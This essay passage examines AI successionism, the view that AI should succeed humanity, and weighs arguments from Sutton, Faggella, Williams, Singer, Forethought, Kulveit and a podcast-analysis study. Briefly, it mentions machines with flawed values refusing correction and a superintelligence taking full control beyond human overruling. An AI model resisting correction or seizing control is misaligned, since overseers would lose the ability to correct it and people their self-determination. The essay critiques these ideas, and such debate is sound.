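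Some successionists don't seem to mind if humanity dies out. After the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived, because human text had trained the AIs and the human spirit would in some sense live on. By Faggella's standard, this kind of survival is inadequate, because a library also contains human text, and its survival wouldn't mean the flame was safe.

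Consciousness alone wouldn't be enough to justify giving way to machines, because conscious machines could be miserable. If companies could run a billion copies of a mind, a mistake about what it felt like to be that mind would matter more than almost any mistake people have made. The risk of such misery counts against handing over to AI hastily, but also against keeping conscious machines as servants forever.

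### Whether people should accept what is inevitable

Sutton's forecast that AI will take over often appears alongside his view that we should welcome it, but the first doesn't support the second. Everyone dies eventually, yet we don't conclude that murder is acceptable or that doctors should stop treating cancer. Even if AI were certain to take over in the end, it would matter whether that happened in 2030 or 3030, and whether people had agreed to it.

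Campaigning for succession is also odd if succession is inevitable, because it would then happen without the campaign. If engineers who believe in succession work harder to bring it about, their belief is one of its causes, and they can't excuse the result by saying that nobody could have prevented it.

### Whether evolution has a direction worth serving

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing technology as fast as possible. He calls it a "meta-religion" and says it has no particular loyalty to biology. According to Vox, its followers have faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems. Sutton's four stages also suggest progress.

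Evolution has no general drive towards greater complexity or intelligence. Fish that settle in dark caves lose their eyes, many parasites become simpler than their ancestors, and bacteria thrive without a brain. Intelligence increased in a few lineages where it helped. Even if the universe did have a direction, people wouldn't be obliged to help it along. Physics suggests that the universe is running down towards a state in which nothing can live, but no one thinks we have a duty to speed that up.

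Tivy offers a more interesting version. He suggests that the process which produced us is itself good. To get from there to accepting succession, someone would need to argue roughly as follows:

1. Human beings, and the things they care about, are good.
2. A long struggle that nobody controlled produced them.
3. A process that produces such good things is good, and will probably produce more of them.
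4. People therefore have reason to accept what it produces next, even if that is AI which displaces them.

This argument is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to know what posthumans would value. Our ancestors couldn't have described modern friendship or music, and we are glad that their limited imagination didn't determine the future. But the same process produced smallpox and wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. We think well of it partly because we are among the few species still here to judge it. People who resist AI are also products of the process, so if we should trust whatever it produces, we should trust their resistance too. Tivy himself recommends slower development and careful training, which would make little sense if the outcome were bound to be good.

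Someone could even use evolution to argue against succession. Natural selection has tested human instincts, including ones nobody understands, over an immense period, whereas AI is only decades old. Suppose that ants as intelligent as pigeons replaced all ordinary ants, but had no urge to dig nests or feed their young. They would soon die out, leaving neither kind. Machines might likewise be clever enough to defeat humanity but lack something they needed to last.

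Impartial people have a reason to oppose a quick replacement of humanity by machines, since they too would lose everything if the machines failed. The risk of failure is a less convincing argument for human rule, because machines could study human societies and keep people around to learn from them. Human control would help mainly if the machines' values were flawed, because the machines might then refuse to let anyone correct them.

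### Loyalty to one's own kind

In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. The term likens favouring humans to racism and implies that a fair-minded person would consider what each being is like and ignore its species.

The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He argued that the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. People can therefore put humans first without claiming that humans have cosmic importance. They are acting on human values, which are the only ones they have. He thought racists usually feel obliged to invent supporting claims about the people they despise, whereas "she is a human being" works as a reason by itself.

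Williams then imagined that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens had come to manage the Earth and concluded that it would be better to remove us. Some humans might agree with them on principle. Williams thought the only question left at this point would be whose side you were on.

Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to popularise the idea of speciesism, replied that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make doubt look like treason. His reply has force because loyalty to humanity wouldn't justify torturing an alien for fun, or creating conscious machines and ignoring their pain. If loyalty were all that mattered, the machines could be loyal to their own kind too, and the stronger side would win.

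But people can reject the aliens' plan without appealing to loyalty. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and sharing out his organs. She might care about all six equally and still be wrong to do it, because the visitor has a right not to be killed for other people's benefit. Similarly, someone could give machines and humans equal standing and still deny that machines may remove humans to increase total value. The argument for succession needs both impartiality and the much more disputed view that only the total counts.

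Sigal Samuel, who reported on the symposium for Vox, is closer to Williams's view. She argues that value is always value *to* someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This answers the appeal to a cosmic viewpoint and gives people a reason to refuse extinction. But Faggella's conscious machines would also be valuable to themselves, so her argument doesn't show that they don't matter.

*Why I am not a successionist*, an essay on LessWrong, distinguishes changing into something new from being replaced by it. Humans evolved from earlier apes, and the writer has no objection if our descendants change just as much. The essay contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The writer prefers a future in which our actual descendants spread through space,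 even if they do so more slowly and that future contains less total value. But if human extinction were nearly certain anyway, the writer would consider a worthy AI better than nothing.

The llamas are disturbing because they aren't the chimpanzees' descendants and because they sterilised the chimpanzees without asking. The lack of consent seems to matter more, since the story would still be horrible if the chimpanzees' own grandchildren had done it. Kinship also weakens with distance, and plenty of people would feel no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a friendly machine. But hardly anyone thinks that strangers have the right to sterilise them.

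### Self-determination

Teslo objects on grounds of consent, and directs most of her objection at people who want humanity to survive. She says she has little to say to anyone who welcomes extinction. She worries more about the hope, common in San Francisco, that a benevolent AI will look after people and decide their future for them. She quotes Scott Alexander, who considers several forms of handover and seems to favour one in which people build an AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo asks how anyone could be sure enough that the AI is benevolent. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another or what would happen to their relationships.

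People value making their own decisions even when somebody else would decide better. A patient may refuse an operation that her doctor rightly recommends, and colonies demanded independence without proving that they would govern themselves more efficiently. Defenders of handing control to AI can point out that voters already delegate interest rates to central banks and disputes to courts, but a parliament can usually change those arrangements, whereas nobody could overrule a superintelligence that had taken full control.

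Forethought's essay on handing decisions to AI gives the opposing case, arguing that AIs would make much better decisions than people on many important subjects, including moral ones. It favours AIs that would revise their values after careful reflection, because locking in today's values would probably miss almost everything a good future could contain. People once accepted slavery, and it would be surprising if we had stopped making moral mistakes.

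This is a good argument for taking such an AI's advice and perhaps letting it change our minds. It doesn't show that people should give up the power to reject that advice. If the AI's moral discoveries were sound, it could try to explain them, and people could adopt them at their own pace. Forethought's case is stronger where delay would be disastrous or where people were harming others who had no vote, such as conscious machines. Our right to govern ourselves doesn't entitle us to govern them however we like, so a fair settlement might have to give both sides a share of power.

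Samuel thinks opponents of succession also need an attractive idea of what humanity should become. The usual response, which she finds in a recent encyclical by Pope Leo, is to use technology to cure disease but not to enhance people. She considers this inadequate because humans have always changed. Farming changed our diet and the shape of our jaws, and algorithms are now changing our attention. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the older view "the naive version of humanism", and Samuel wants a new humanism for deciding which changes to accept and which to refuse.

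Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) explains why humanism is in trouble. Humanism takes human value and agency as the foundation of everything else, so people who expect machines to surpass them in industry, politics and even philosophy wonder what is left for humanity. Part of the answer is that human value never depended on being the best at anything. Parents don't love a child less when they meet a cleverer one. Agency is harder to preserve, because a person can be valued by everyone around her and still have no say in what happens.

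### Musk's bootloader and the spread of the idea

Musk posted his remark about a "biological bootloader" on X on 5 October 2026, and it had 5.6 million views when Torres wrote about it nine days later. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying and took it to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought it had finally made Musk's aims clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI read it similarly and noted that Musk had also suggested that AI models have interests that count morally.

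Part of the shock was that Musk, as Teslo notes, first became interested in AI as a way to fight Page's successionism. Teslo thinks he now seems to have made peace with it. Musk had used the image of humans as a "bootloader" as early as 2014. Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which Teslo considers the best account of the impulse to welcome our demise, also describes humans as a bootloader, or intermediate step, and proposes that creating our successors might fulfil our purpose.

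One sentence on social media is weak evidence of what Musk wants. He called the spread of superintelligence a success and did not say that humans should disappear. The bootloader metaphor does suggest that our main job is to start something else, but a computer normally keeps its bootloader because it needs one every time it starts.

Torres complains that the attention to successionists hides a larger group. Torres's examples of this attention include Samuel's article from May and a then-recent essay on successionism by the statistician Olle Häggström, who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI.

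In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that it hurts to think about rapid AI progress and its dangers at the same time, especially for people who are contributing to both. Successionism relieves the discomfort so, on this account, it tends to spread whether or not it is true. Palladium describes a similar state of mind among people who fear AI but build it anyway. On good days they hope their work will show them how to control it, and on bad days they can't think of anything else to do.

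Kulveit's account is plausible, but it doesn't show whether successionists are right. The belief that humans are special is comforting too, and a successionist could explain it away just as easily. Many people also reach their views by thinking about consciousness and value, and their reasons deserve an answer. The account is more useful as a warning to someone who notices the idea starting to appeal to her soon after joining an AI company.

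### Protector or successor

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives some idea of how often people make these arguments. It analyses all but two of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many well-known AI researchers and executives, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, and a third compared the results and produced a final version with 1,943 conclusions. The study also sorts the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements.

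On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the points behind each disagreement. About 40% of these points were claims about causes, 26% were forecasts and only 11% were value judgements. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, disagree completely about whether people can control advanced AI, but both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

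The researchers grouped some of the arguments under the question of whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. They counted 20 lines of reasoning on the optimistic side and 16 on the pessimistic side, including these:

| Argument | Side | Lines of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps humanity avoid nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats | Optimistic | 6 |
| Machines carry Earth's life and human legacy into space, even if biological humans die | Optimistic | 4 |
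| AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species | Pessimistic | 7 |
| Losing every conscious mind would destroy all value | Pessimistic | 3 |
| Machines can survive over cosmic time and biological humans can't | Pessimistic | 2 |

These counts are small and describe the guests of one podcast rather than experts or the public in general. The extraction seems reliable, since two human reviewers checked 200 lines of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. But guests often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements, compared with about 9% of the factual claims. Koçak and colleagues argue that they are therefore unlikely to have missed a large conflict over values, since inferred judgements could also count as disagreements.

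Succession may still be an exception to their general finding. Some guests expect machines to outlast biological humans in space, and welcome this because something of Earth will survive. Others make nearly the same forecast but consider it bad news because people won't survive. Better evidence about machines or space travel wouldn't resolve this disagreement.
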